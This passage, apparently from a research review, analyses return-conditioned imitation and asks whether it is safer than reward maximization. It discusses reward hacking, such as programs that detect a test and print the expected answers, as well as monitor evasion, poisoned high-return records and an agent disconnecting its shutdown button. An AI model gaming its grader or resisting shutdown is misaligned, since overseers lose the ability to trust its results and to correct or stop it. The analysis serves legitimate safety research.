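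*Regularization* makes the loop more stable. The 2025 paper regularizes by mixing a small share of random actions into each new policy, which resembles the online decision transformer's penalty on predictability. The analysis can then cover unlimited rounds without the special conditions, but the agent always takes some inferior actions.

Regularization can also speed up the rise of an unintended action. Suppose the agent with the one-in-a-million action has ten possible actions, and 1% of its choices are random. Every action then has a probability of at least 0.1% in every round, so the unintended one can't disappear from a large dataset. It also becomes the more likely choice after 11 rounds instead of 20.

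### A buffer full of lucky attempts

A buffer that keeps only the highest returns creates another problem in random environments. Suppose an agent can't improve and its returns vary only by luck, following a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The buffer keeps the best 100 attempts.

| Attempts so far | Average return in the buffer | Agent's actual average |
|---|---|---|
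| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 77 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 84 | 50 |

Under the rule that Srivastava and colleagues used, the agent would receive higher targets as the buffer's average rose, and its training data would seem to show steady progress.

The buffer can also make behavior worse. In the gambling game, a0 either gains 5 points or loses 15, and a2 always gains 1. After 600 random games, a buffer that keeps the 100 highest-scoring games will consist almost entirely of games in which a0 gained 5 points. The network then learns to choose a0 whatever the command. Half of its new games lose 15 points, but those never enter the buffer, so the average return in the buffer stays at 5 while the agent averages −5. A buffer that discards the oldest games instead would include the losses, but conditioning on 5 points would still select a0.

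These results come from calculations, not a training run. Štrupl and colleagues also argue, without an experiment, that such a buffer can hurt when high returns are hard to reach, moderate ones are easy, and attempts at high returns often end badly. They add that it can help when the only returns are 0 and 1, because the buffer then fills with successes, every command is for a success, and the loop becomes reward-weighted regression. If success means scoring 5 points, the same happens to the gambling agent, and it converges to a0.

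### Adding reward back to the loss

The loop can also stall because the agent never discovers anything better. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with a task in which the agent picks one number between −1 and 1. The reward peaks at 0, but the log contains only numbers near the two ends, where the reward is low. A return-conditioned network learns which number goes with each low return, so a request for a high return falls outside its data. A value learner estimates how the reward changes with the number and can follow the slope to the peak. In the paper's test, the value learner quickly found the peak and the online decision transformer didn't.

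Adding a second term to the online decision transformer's loss, which rewards actions with a high estimated value, raised the average score after practice from 55.1 to 88.4 over 12 robot datasets. On the four datasets that came from random behavior, the average rose from 18 to 66. Raising the target return slowly did not solve the problem.

The value term accounted for most of the agent's performance. Without any imitation during practice, the agent still averaged 87.6 on the same datasets. Imitation mattered more in mazes and in tasks with a robotic hand, where agents that practiced with the value term alone often failed. Yan and colleagues think these agents had trouble recovering from bad policies they had picked up while exploring.

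*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) removes imitation from the practice stage. It uses GRPO, an algorithm developed for language models. The agent makes a group of short attempts from the same point in a task, and training makes the actions in the above-average attempts more likely and those in the below-average attempts less likely.

Luo and Zhu also had to stop relabeling. GRPO compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that chose it. If the agent chose the action with a target of 7,200 and the algorithm relabels the attempt as 2,000, the comparison uses the wrong probabilities. With relabeling, the Hopper agent improved briefly and then collapsed, and an agent learning to open a door with a robotic hand learned nothing. Luo and Zhu report that without relabeling, their method did better than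 earlier online decision transformers on several benchmarks. Their network still receives a target return as input, but its training now explicitly maximizes reward.

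## Does the problem arise in language models and robots conditioned on reward?

Luck is a smaller problem for language models than for robots, because the word a model chooses is always the word that appears in the text. Chance still affects the result when the model uses tools, talks to people or gets its reward from a noisy grader. For robots, chance affects every attempt, and the labels used to train them retain some of its effect. Language models also have a separate problem, which is that a text can earn a high reward by exploiting a fault in the grader, and conditioning on high reward favors such texts.

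### Reward tokens

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, applied return conditioning to GPT-2, an early language model. Their method is a loop much like the one in upside-down reinforcement learning:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a scoring program rates each continuation.
2. The algorithm sorts all the continuations so far by score and divides them into equal groups, five in the main experiment. Each group has its own *reward token*, a special symbol that goes in front of the prompt.
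3. The model trains with log loss to produce each continuation from its prompt and reward token, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations with the top group's token, and the loop repeats.

Users of the finished model also enter the top token. Because the groups are relative, the top token stands for better and better text as training continues. Text generated with the lowest token improved too.

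The main experiment trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, with rewards from Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude a comment is. The researchers then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced this to 4.4%, and training with Quark reduced it to 3.5%. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's.

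Training only on the top group reduced toxicity further, but the text became much less fluent and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. As with the decision transformer on Atari, the model seems to learn something useful from the worse examples. When the model collected new text during the loop with random tokens instead of the top one, its average worst-case toxicity was 0.29 rather than 0.19.

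Perspective supplied both the reward and the main test results, so text that it wrongly scored as less toxic would have looked like progress. Human raters provide a partial check. They judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. When they compared Quark with PPO, they judged each less toxic in 12% of pairs, although on unfamiliar story prompts they favored Quark in 15% and PPO in 8%. The improvement over GPT-2 was therefore real, but the evidence that Quark outperforms PPO is weaker than the automatic scores suggest.

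### "Good" and "bad" text in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues moved the labels to pretraining, when a model learns from a very large collection of text. A program scores each sentence or line and puts a "good" marker before those above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trains on all the marked text with log loss, and a user starts generation with the "good" marker.

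The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On a scale where 1 means certainly toxic, the models' text averaged 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the markers. The method also worked for avoiding personal information and for following a style guide in computer code. Discarding the bad text also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

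Adding the markers late was less effective. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

Luck has little effect on the scores here, because the scoring program gives the same text the same score each time. The people who wrote the text also had no reason to exploit flaws in this particular program. But Quark trains on text from a model that is already being trained to score well, so its data can accumulate text that exploits the scorer's flaws.

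Prompts can still partly overcome the "good" marker. When another language model was used to search for prompts that would provoke bad text, the marked models resisted far better than ordinary ones over ten rounds, but their scores kept getting worse and did not clearly level off.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain how context can have this effect. If text comes in several kinds, an ordinary model's prediction is a weighted average:

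P(next token | context) = sum over kinds of P(next token | context, kind) × P(kind | context)

Whoever writes the context can change the second factor, and so push the model towards a different kind of text. Conditioning on the kind removes that factor in theory, but if the kind is marked inside the text, the surrounding text can still outweigh the marker. Castillo and colleagues therefore give their 3-billion-parameter model a separate input for labels, which the text can't alter. The model resisted adversarial prompts that overcame the usual steering methods in comparable open models.

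Their labels now describe the content of the coming text instead of its reward, using 844 features derived from the internal activity of another language model. Users choose which features to turn on or off. Other successors have also changed the method. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag only into unsafe text, then steers the model away from text in which it would predict the tag. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) cites control tokens as early work on safety in pretraining, but its method trains on preferences between the model's outputs.

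### Why writing adds no luck

Russo's Proposition 6.1 bounds the error in a trained model's success rate by √(MΔ/2). The bound has a short derivation for text written in response to a single prompt, where M is 1.

Because nothing random follows the choice of a token, the probability of a complete text is the product of its token probabilities. Under exact conditioning, the intermediate factors cancel as they did for the berry picker, leaving P(text | success). The excess log loss Δ is the KL divergence between this distribution and the trained model's. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the difference in the probability of any event:

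|P(event, trained model) − P(event, exact conditioning)| ≤ √(Δ/2)

The model incurs no penalty for distribution shift, because it reaches partial texts as often as they occur in the successful data. But Δ is the total excess loss over a whole text, so a Δ of 0.02 allows an average excess loss of only 0.00002 per token in a 1,000-token answer.

Russo states that M is 1 for text generation in general, but with more than one prompt this also requires every prompt to have the same success rate. Suppose users ask two questions equally often, and the original model answers the first correctly 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. About 98% of the successful answers are then to the first question, so the model gets very little training on the second, even though users ask it just as often.

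When a language model uses tools or talks with people, its reward again depends partly on luck outside its control. A search engine may return a useful page for a query one week but not the next. A customer may accept an offer that most others would refuse. Successful transcripts therefore contain useful pages and agreeable customers more often than the model will encounter them, just as the successful apprentices encountered fewer frozen wells.

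### A grader that the model can fool

Suppose a model writes programs, and a test script grades them. Honest attempts pass 1% of the time. Another 0.5% of samples exploit the script, perhaps by detecting the test and printing the expected answers, and these always pass. In 10,000 samples there are 50 exploits, all of which pass, and 9,950 honest attempts, of which about 100 pass:

P(exploit | pass) = 50 / (50 + 99.5) ≈ 33%

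A model conditioned on passing reproduces this share. It exploits the script in a third of its samples, 67 times as often as before. The problem is worse on harder tasks:

| Honest attempts that pass | Exploits among passing samples |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 83% |

Better training doesn't help, because the exploits are part of the distribution the model is supposed to learn. Pinsker's inequality applies to exploits as well as successes, so a model with an excess log loss of 0.02 must exploit the script in at least 23% of its samples.

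A less accurate model could produce a larger share of exploits. Exact conditioning would produce only programs that passed, so a second round of sampling and conditioning would leave the share of exploits at a third. But a network may learn to write exploits without learning what makes an honest program correct. Its honest attempts would then still pass only 1% of the time, and those successes would be like lucky gambles, because the network hasn't learned which choices led to them. The overall pass rate would rise from 1.5% to 34%, almost entirely because of exploits, and after a second round exploits would make up 98% of the passing samples.

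A noisy grader causes a different problem. Suppose 1% of answers are correct and always pass, while the grader also passes 5% of wrong answers at random. Only 17% of the passing answers are correct, so a model conditioned on passing is right 17% of the time. It passes only 21% of the time because it can't reproduce the grader's random mistakes. Grading each answer several times and using the average would fix most of this problem, but it wouldn't help with the exploits, which pass every time.

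A second label that marks exploits could help if someone can detect them. Lu and colleagues note that developers can delete the tokens for toxic groups before releasing a model, but without a second label, exploits would carry the same top token as honest successes. Suppose a monitor catches 40 of the 50 exploits, and a user requests samples that pass the test and that the monitor doesn't flag. Exploits then fall from 33% to 9% of the model's samples, but all of them are the kind the monitor misses, which made up only 0.1% of the original samples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) proposes a method for ordinary reinforcement learning that uses a weak monitor without teaching the model to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

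### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a high-reward label makes a language model exploit its grader. Such a test could train a model on graded attempts that include known exploits, then compare how often it cheats with a "pass" label, a "fail" label and no label.

The exploits such a test would need are realistic. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* notes that developers have reported *reward hacking*, earning high reward in ways they didn't intend, in their recent leading models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models that hadn't been trained on the tasks earned high visible reward in small simulated worlds while doing badly on hidden safety goals.

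*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) has the closest experiment. It compared original models with versions trained to hack rewards, using synthetic documents to change what the models believed the grader wanted. The reward hackers sided with the grader over other authorities, such as the user, more than the original models did. The documents never mentioned the exploits from training, so the reward hackers had apparently learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader. A reward label might trigger the same tendency, but the experiment didn't use one.

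*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses instructions instead of conditioning on reward. One instruction makes passing the grading script the model's only goal, and another forbids reward hacks. The first resembles a request for high reward, but a model can interpret it as ordinary language, whereas it learns what a reward token means only from the attempts labeled with it.

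### Robots conditioned on advantage

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built the best-known recent system of this kind. Its model π\*0.6 takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a pair of robot arms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025, *π\*0.6*) added a short text to the input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

People first mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty for failing, so faster successes have higher returns. A value function learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. The algorithm then scores each recorded movement:

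advantage = reward over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before

Movements with an advantage above a threshold for the task get the positive label. All corrections by human operators, who sometimes take over when the robot makes a mistake, also get the positive label. The model trains on both good and bad movements, but it is always given the positive label when it runs.

The comparison model had the same pretraining and further training on human demonstrations, but no data from its own attempts. Adding such data more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Both measures come from new attempts, so lucky labels in the training data can't have inflated them.

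Much of this gain could have come from the extra data or the human corrections, but two other tests suggest that the labels helped. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of learning without corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. On the same task, π\*0.6 was far faster than both PPO and a method that gives good movements more weight, though all three were trained on the same data. In a third test, the researchers counted a folded shirt as a success only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time from a starting position in which it had often failed. Changing the definition of success can therefore change a robot's behavior quickly.

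### How much luck the robot's labels contain

Conditioning on the advantage can fix the luck problem, but only if the advantage averages over chance events. The value function does this for everything after the next few steps, but within those steps the label depends on what happened in one attempt.

Suppose a robot has to separate two sheets of cardboard that are stuck together. A careful pull always leaves 100 steps to finish the task. A hard pull works 60% of the time and leaves 80 steps, but otherwise it bends the cardboard and leaves 200, for an average of 128. If the robot has tried each pull equally often, the expected time before a pull is 114 steps. A careful pull then has an advantage of 14, while a hard pull has an advantage of 34 when it works and −86 when it doesn't.

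| Threshold for a positive label | Hard pulls after conditioning | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 50% | 114 |
| 0 | 37.5% | 110.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 128 |

Conditioning helps with a threshold of 0, but with a threshold of 20, only the lucky hard pulls count as positive, so the robot always pulls hard, which is the worse gamble. A learned Q-function would average the hard pull's two outcomes and give it an advantage of −14. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function would be better in principle, but they found their simpler estimate very reliable.

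They also warn against a common way of strengthening a label, called *classifier-free guidance*. It multiplies each action's original probability by a power of the change that the label causes:

new P(action) ∝ P(action) × (P(action | positive) / P(action))^β

A β of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. If the label raises a movement's probability from 1% to 3% under ordinary conditioning, a β of 5 raises it to 73%. The researchers found that high settings can push the robot to the extremes of its recorded behavior and make it move aggressively, so they preferred to adjust the threshold. They also restarted training from the original pretrained model after each round of data collection, which helped prevent drift.

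Physical Intelligence's next general-purpose model, π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses a wider range of labels. It learned from both successes and failures, with labels for the length of the attempt, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at the time. A user can request a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes. On tasks such as making espresso, the model matched specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. However, its training data included attempts by robots trained with reinforcement learning, so the labels weren't its only source of skill. The company has also continued to develop reinforcement learning methods, including a faster online method released in March 2026.

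The length label makes π0.7 more like the original form of return conditioning, because under the reward used for π\*0.6, the length of a successful attempt determines its return. A short attempt may be the result of skill or of luck, such as the shirt landing flat on the table, and a label for the whole attempt can't distinguish the two. The mistake labels provide some of the missing detail, because people assign them to particular parts of an attempt.

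## Is return-conditioned imitation safer than explicit reward maximization?

Return-conditioned imitation can be safer than unrestrained reward maximization when people have shown how to do a task well and the user requests a result they often achieved. It loses much of this advantage when the user requests an extreme result or when the agent trains repeatedly on its own attempts. The evidence is mostly argument and calculation, because nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how often the two kinds of agent cause harm.

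### The case for safety

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks (2022) argues that an agent trained to imitate human attempts has several advantages over one trained to maximize reward. Marks calls these arguments sketches and proposes experiments to test them.

An agent that learns by trial and error may knock over vases before it learns that its movements knock them over. Return-conditioned imitation avoids this when the agent learns from a fixed log, because the agent doesn't act during training. As Marks notes, other offline methods share this advantage, including those that maximize a learned value.

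Human data can also convey values that the reward leaves out. If nobody in the log knocked over a vase, because people know that others dislike broken vases, an imitator is unlikely to knock one over even if the reward doesn't account for vases. An imitator is also less likely than a reward maximizer to discover new behavior of any kind, including deceiving its users or falsifying its score. However, it can do little better than the best people in the log.

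The argument about vases works best when the harmful action is absent from the data. Suppose 1% of the logged workers broke a vase because they were rushing, and all of those who did finished among the fastest 10%. An agent conditioned on finishing in the fastest 10% would break a vase in one out of ten attempts.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) identify another source of restraint. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The players in the training data chose at random, so only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond in only a third of its games, although it would win every game by choosing three diamonds.

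The model chooses its first card as if a less capable player would choose the rest. For the same reason, it would tend to avoid a harmful plan that needs several unusual steps in a row. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could preserve this weakness to keep a model from carrying out dangerous plans. But the weakness hinders useful plans just as much, and retraining removes it. If the model trains repeatedly on its own winning games, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 33% to 50%, then 67%, then 80%.

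### Marks's caveats

An imitator may behave unpredictably in a situation unlike any in its data. A reader of Marks's post objected that an agent might do anything if it drifts too close to a vase, where no human ever went. Marks offers some weak evidence against this. When people gave nonsense prompts to the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model GPT-3, the models still produced normal-looking pictures and text.

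Harmful behavior may also differ very little from good behavior. Suppose a task takes 1,000 actions, and at one of them a model has a 1% chance of falsifying its results, which no human in the training data did. This adds only −log 0.99, or about 0.01, to the log loss for the whole task. Training would therefore do little to correct it, but someone who ran the agent 100 times should expect about one falsified result.

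Marks also warns that a network might form its own goals while learning to predict, then predict well during training and pursue something else later. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, are more hopeful. They think a model is more likely to learn prediction as intended than most other goals, because prediction is a simple objective. But they add that supervised training on data unlike the original data may not preserve a model's safety, so training with log loss does not by itself guarantee safety.

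### How quickly would a bad strategy spread?

Marks is most interested in agents that keep learning from their own attempts, because these could become more capable than the people they first imitated. Marks expects such an agent to adopt new strategies slowly. If it happened to find a deceptive strategy with a very high reward, that strategy would still be rare in its data, and people would have time to give the strategy negative feedback.

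A commenter replied that a capable model might need only one example. A mouse that understands a maze can go straight to the food's new location after finding it there once. Similarly, a model that understood its environment could switch to a new strategy immediately.

Marks answered with an example in which an agent remembers 10,000 attempts and targets a return in the top 5%, which covers 500 of them. The agent cheated in one of those 500. A model that always cheated would predict the other 499 very badly, so training on log loss should make cheating only slightly more likely.

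This answer is right for an exact imitator, but the delay isn't very long. If the agent retrains after every attempt and replaces its oldest memory, its chance of cheating on the next attempt is the number of remembered cheats divided by 500. On average, it would cheat in a tenth of its attempts after about 2,200 more attempts, and in all of them after about 3,400.

The answer also depends on the percentile target. If the user requests a return that only a single cheating attempt earned, an exact imitator will cheat every time. The online decision transformer had a fixed target, so it lacked the protection that Marks describes. Marks also acknowledges that a rule that exponentially favors higher returns could adopt bad behavior more easily.

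One of Marks's suggestions for slowing the change is to draw a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human attempts. With a top-5% target, each complete replacement of the agent's attempts makes a rare, high-scoring cheat 20 times as common if there is no human data, and still 10 times as common if half the data is human. The growth stops only if the human share exceeds 95%.

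### The experiments Marks proposed

Marks proposed several experiments, each comparing online imitators with other reinforcement learners and with an imitator trained further to maximize reward under a KL penalty:

- **Small grid worlds.** In one, an agent can push a box into a corner and never get it out. In another, it should water tomatoes but can put a bucket on its head so that every tomato looks watered. The agent would first learn from people who behave well. Researchers would then record which bad behaviors appear during practice, how soon, and whether they appear suddenly.
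- **Text summaries.** Earlier researchers found that training a model too hard against a fixed reward model produced summaries people disliked. The test would measure how quickly this happens to an online imitator.
- **Atari games.** The game Qbert contains a bug that gives unlimited points. Researchers would check whether the agent finds it.
- **Longer practice.** The online decision transformer would practice for longer, to see how much performance the method gives up in exchange for safety.

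A reader suggested adding artificial exploits to NetHack, a difficult computer game in which agents still had a lot of room to improve.

No one seems to have published results from the safety tests. In the closest experiment, Douglas and colleagues conditioned a small decision transformer on winning at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. After two rounds of training on its own games, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where 1 means winning every game. This shows that such training can improve a conditioned imitator, but the model had no way to cheat, so the experiment couldn't test whether the training also encourages cheating.

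There is better evidence that an online agent may perform much worse if it relies only on imitation. The online decision transformer did much better after practice when Yan, Schwing and Wang added a value term to its loss.

### Would the agent disable its off-switch?

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or turn it off. Raymond D (2024) argues in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* that return-conditioned imitators are somewhat corrigible without special training.

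The argument uses an Atari game in which a supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a shutdown button each time it is played. The button ends the game and sets the player's reward to zero, but the player can disconnect it without penalty. A reward maximizer should disconnect it immediately. A decision transformer predicts what successful players did, so it will rarely disconnect the button if they rarely did.

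Suppose one logged player in 1,000 disconnected the button at the start and the rest never did. A tenth of all uninterrupted games reach the target score. The probability of reaching it is then 10% with the button disconnected and 9.9% with it connected:

P(disconnect | target) = 0.001 × 0.1 / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.099) ≈ 0.00101

Conditioning raises the probability of disconnecting from 0.1% to 0.101%. Raising the target doesn't change this as long as the target becomes harder to reach by the same factor with and without the button, because the ratio of 0.1 to 0.099 stays the same.

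A reader replied that the result could change if the supervisor might press the button at any step and the user requested a score higher than any in the data. Such a score could be almost impossible to reach with the button connected, which would favor disconnecting it. The table shows results for a 1% chance of a press at each step and targets that require longer games. The last column shows the effect of lowering the *temperature*, which makes a model favor its more likely actions more strongly. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two actions.

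| Chance of a press | Games without a press | Agent disconnects the button | At half the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per game | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% per step, for 100 steps | 37% | 0.3% | 0.0007% |
| 1% per step, for 500 steps | 0.7% | 13% | 2% |
| 1% per step, for 700 steps | 0.09% | 53% | 56% |
| 1% per step, for 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 96% | 99.8% |

Both sides are right, but about different cases. The reader agreed that the agent would seldom disconnect the button in the original game. But if the agent is given a target return that it can reach only in a very long game, it disconnects the button almost every time, even if only a few players in the data did so.

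Raymond D answered that a model may not take an action that was rare in the data, even if it understands the action's benefit. If 99% of players slap a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them, a model will learn that nearly all winners slap it. This argument holds when the benefit is small, but in the last row of the table, disconnecting makes the target about 23,000 times as likely, which outweighs a prior probability of one in 1,000. Raymond D also suggested lowering the temperature, which reduces the chance of disconnecting in the first rows but increases it once disconnecting is the more likely choice.

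The post also mentions that the example would probably fail if the supervisor needed two steps to shut the player down. Suppose the player can see the supervisor reaching for the button, and the supervisor always follows through. In logged games where the supervisor reached for the button, the only players who got to the target were those who disconnected it. A model conditioned on any positive score would therefore leave the button alone in the 99% of games where the supervisor doesn't reach for it, but disconnect it every time the supervisor tries to shut the player down.

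In the original game, the agent is corrigible partly because it doesn't account for bad luck. None of the games that reached the target included a button press, so the data make disconnecting the button look almost pointless. Removing luck from the conditioning could remove this protection. Disconnecting the button raises the average return by about 1%, so an agent conditioned on the highest average return would do it every time.

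Another reader pointed out that repeated rounds of training would gradually favor players who disconnect the button, and expected the agent to learn to disconnect it by about the time it played well. That timing is probably wrong for the original game. Each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1/0.99, so it takes 687 rounds to go from one in 1,000 to even odds. A move that doubles the chance of success reaches even odds in ten rounds. The agent could therefore play well long before it resisted shutdown.

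If no logged player ever disconnected the button, Brun and Sun's result implies that an exact imitator would never learn to do so over repeated rounds, though a real network might still try.

*Corrigible* here means only that the agent rarely resists shutdown, not that it helps people correct it. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes research towards a fuller form of corrigibility. The proposal relies on models that behave like exact Bayesian predictors, without reinforcement learning or other fine-tuning that would distort their probabilities.

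### Asking for more than people have achieved

Hubinger and colleagues examine a predictor with broad knowledge of the world, such as an advanced language model. When a user requests an unusual text, the prediction depends on who might have written it. An exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022.

The same inference could become dangerous with harder requests. If a user asks for a complete solution to a research problem that people are very unlikely to solve soon, the predictor may infer that a powerful AI wrote it, possibly one that wants to manipulate its readers. The predictor would then output its best guess at what such an AI would write, which could be harmful even if the predictor isn't superintelligent.

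Suppose the predictor believes there is a one in 10,000 chance that a malign AI already exists and would produce whatever text the user requests. If there is a 1% chance that people would produce the text, the malign AI accounts for about 1% of the predictor's answers. If that chance is one in a million, the malign AI accounts for about 99%. The calculation is the same as for the apprentice who floods the workshop, except that here the rare cause comes from the predictor's beliefs and needn't appear in the training data.

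The danger grows with each question a user asks. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of imitating a malign AI, the user should expect an average of one such answer in every 100.

Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking a model for more than it can do, because this adds risk without adding any benefit. A user could make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the results no longer improve. They like decision transformers for this purpose, since a numerical target gives finer control than ordinary reinforcement learning does. But they think a decision transformer could be more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning if a careless user requests a reward much higher than any in its training data.

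Their evidence about real models is thin. In one example, GPT-3.5 ended an article about AI with a note crediting "an AI writer", but this might have been a result of fine-tuning. For small networks, the concern seems remote. When Nguyen, Zheng and Grover gave robot controllers impossible targets in 2022, the controllers either ignored the target or performed badly. Unlike a language model, a model trained only on walking robots has no training data about malign AIs.

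### Errors in values and errors in rewards

A reward maximizer can go wrong by choosing actions whose value it has overestimated. Return-conditioned imitation avoids this error if Chen and colleagues are right about why a decision transformer can do without pessimism.

Return-conditioned imitation doesn't avoid errors in the recorded rewards, because a model given a high target return imitates behavior with high recorded returns, however the agent earned them. Chen and colleagues warn about maliciously designed rewards and point out that future training data may come from questionable sources. They also say that the kinds of errors transformers make in such tasks, and the possible consequences, are underexplored.

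Suppose an attacker adds one false record to every 10,000, each with a higher return than any honest attempt. If a user requests that return, the agent imitates the attacker's behavior every time. If the user requests any return in the top 1%, the agent does so in 1% of attempts. A pessimistic value learner might ignore these records because it assigns low values to actions with little data. In this case, return-conditioned imitation could be less safe because it lacks that pessimism.

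### What the safety claims depend on

Each of the main safety claims needs at least one of four conditions, and each condition also answers a particular objection.

| Condition | Claim that depends on it | Objection that fails when it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate target | Rare harmful actions stay fairly rare | Extreme requests favor resisting shutdown or imitating a malign AI |
| Trusted data | The agent inherits people's unstated values | False records or habitual misconduct supply the high returns |
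| Nearly deterministic environment | The limit on amplification covers the whole attempt | The agent selects luck, or disconnects the button when someone reaches for it |
| Single round of offline training | The agent does no damage while it learns | Harmful strategies spread through the agent's own attempts |

A "moderate" target has to be moderate for the agent's situation. A score that most players reach may be nearly impossible for a player who is about to be shut down.

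Users can check some of this before they run the agent. Russo points out that they can compute the chi-squared policy change from the probabilities that the old and new policies give to actions in the successful trajectories, without new attempts or reward labels. The enormous value for the apprentice with a target of 106 liters would have been a clear warning.

But it can miss dangers that depend on chance. In the frozen well example, the agent floods the workshop on every frozen day, but successful attempts almost never come from those days. The average policy change is therefore only about 0.2, and a sample of a few thousand successes would probably include no frozen days.

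Even if all four conditions hold, a network may have formed its own goals during training, or may behave strangely in an unfamiliar situation. It will also imitate harmful behavior that people in the log considered normal, and will do so more often if the target favors that behavior.

The comparison also depends on which reward maximizer we mean. An imitator with an exponential preference for high returns is equivalent to a reward maximizer with a KL penalty, as Marks also notes. In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, an imitator conditioned on the top 1% of returns is equivalent to a policy that maximizes average return without making any trajectory more than 100 times as likely as it was in the data. Both sample from the best 1% of trajectories. The imitator's advantage over an unrestrained maximizer therefore comes from the limit on how far it can depart from the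 data, and an explicit maximizer can have the same limit.
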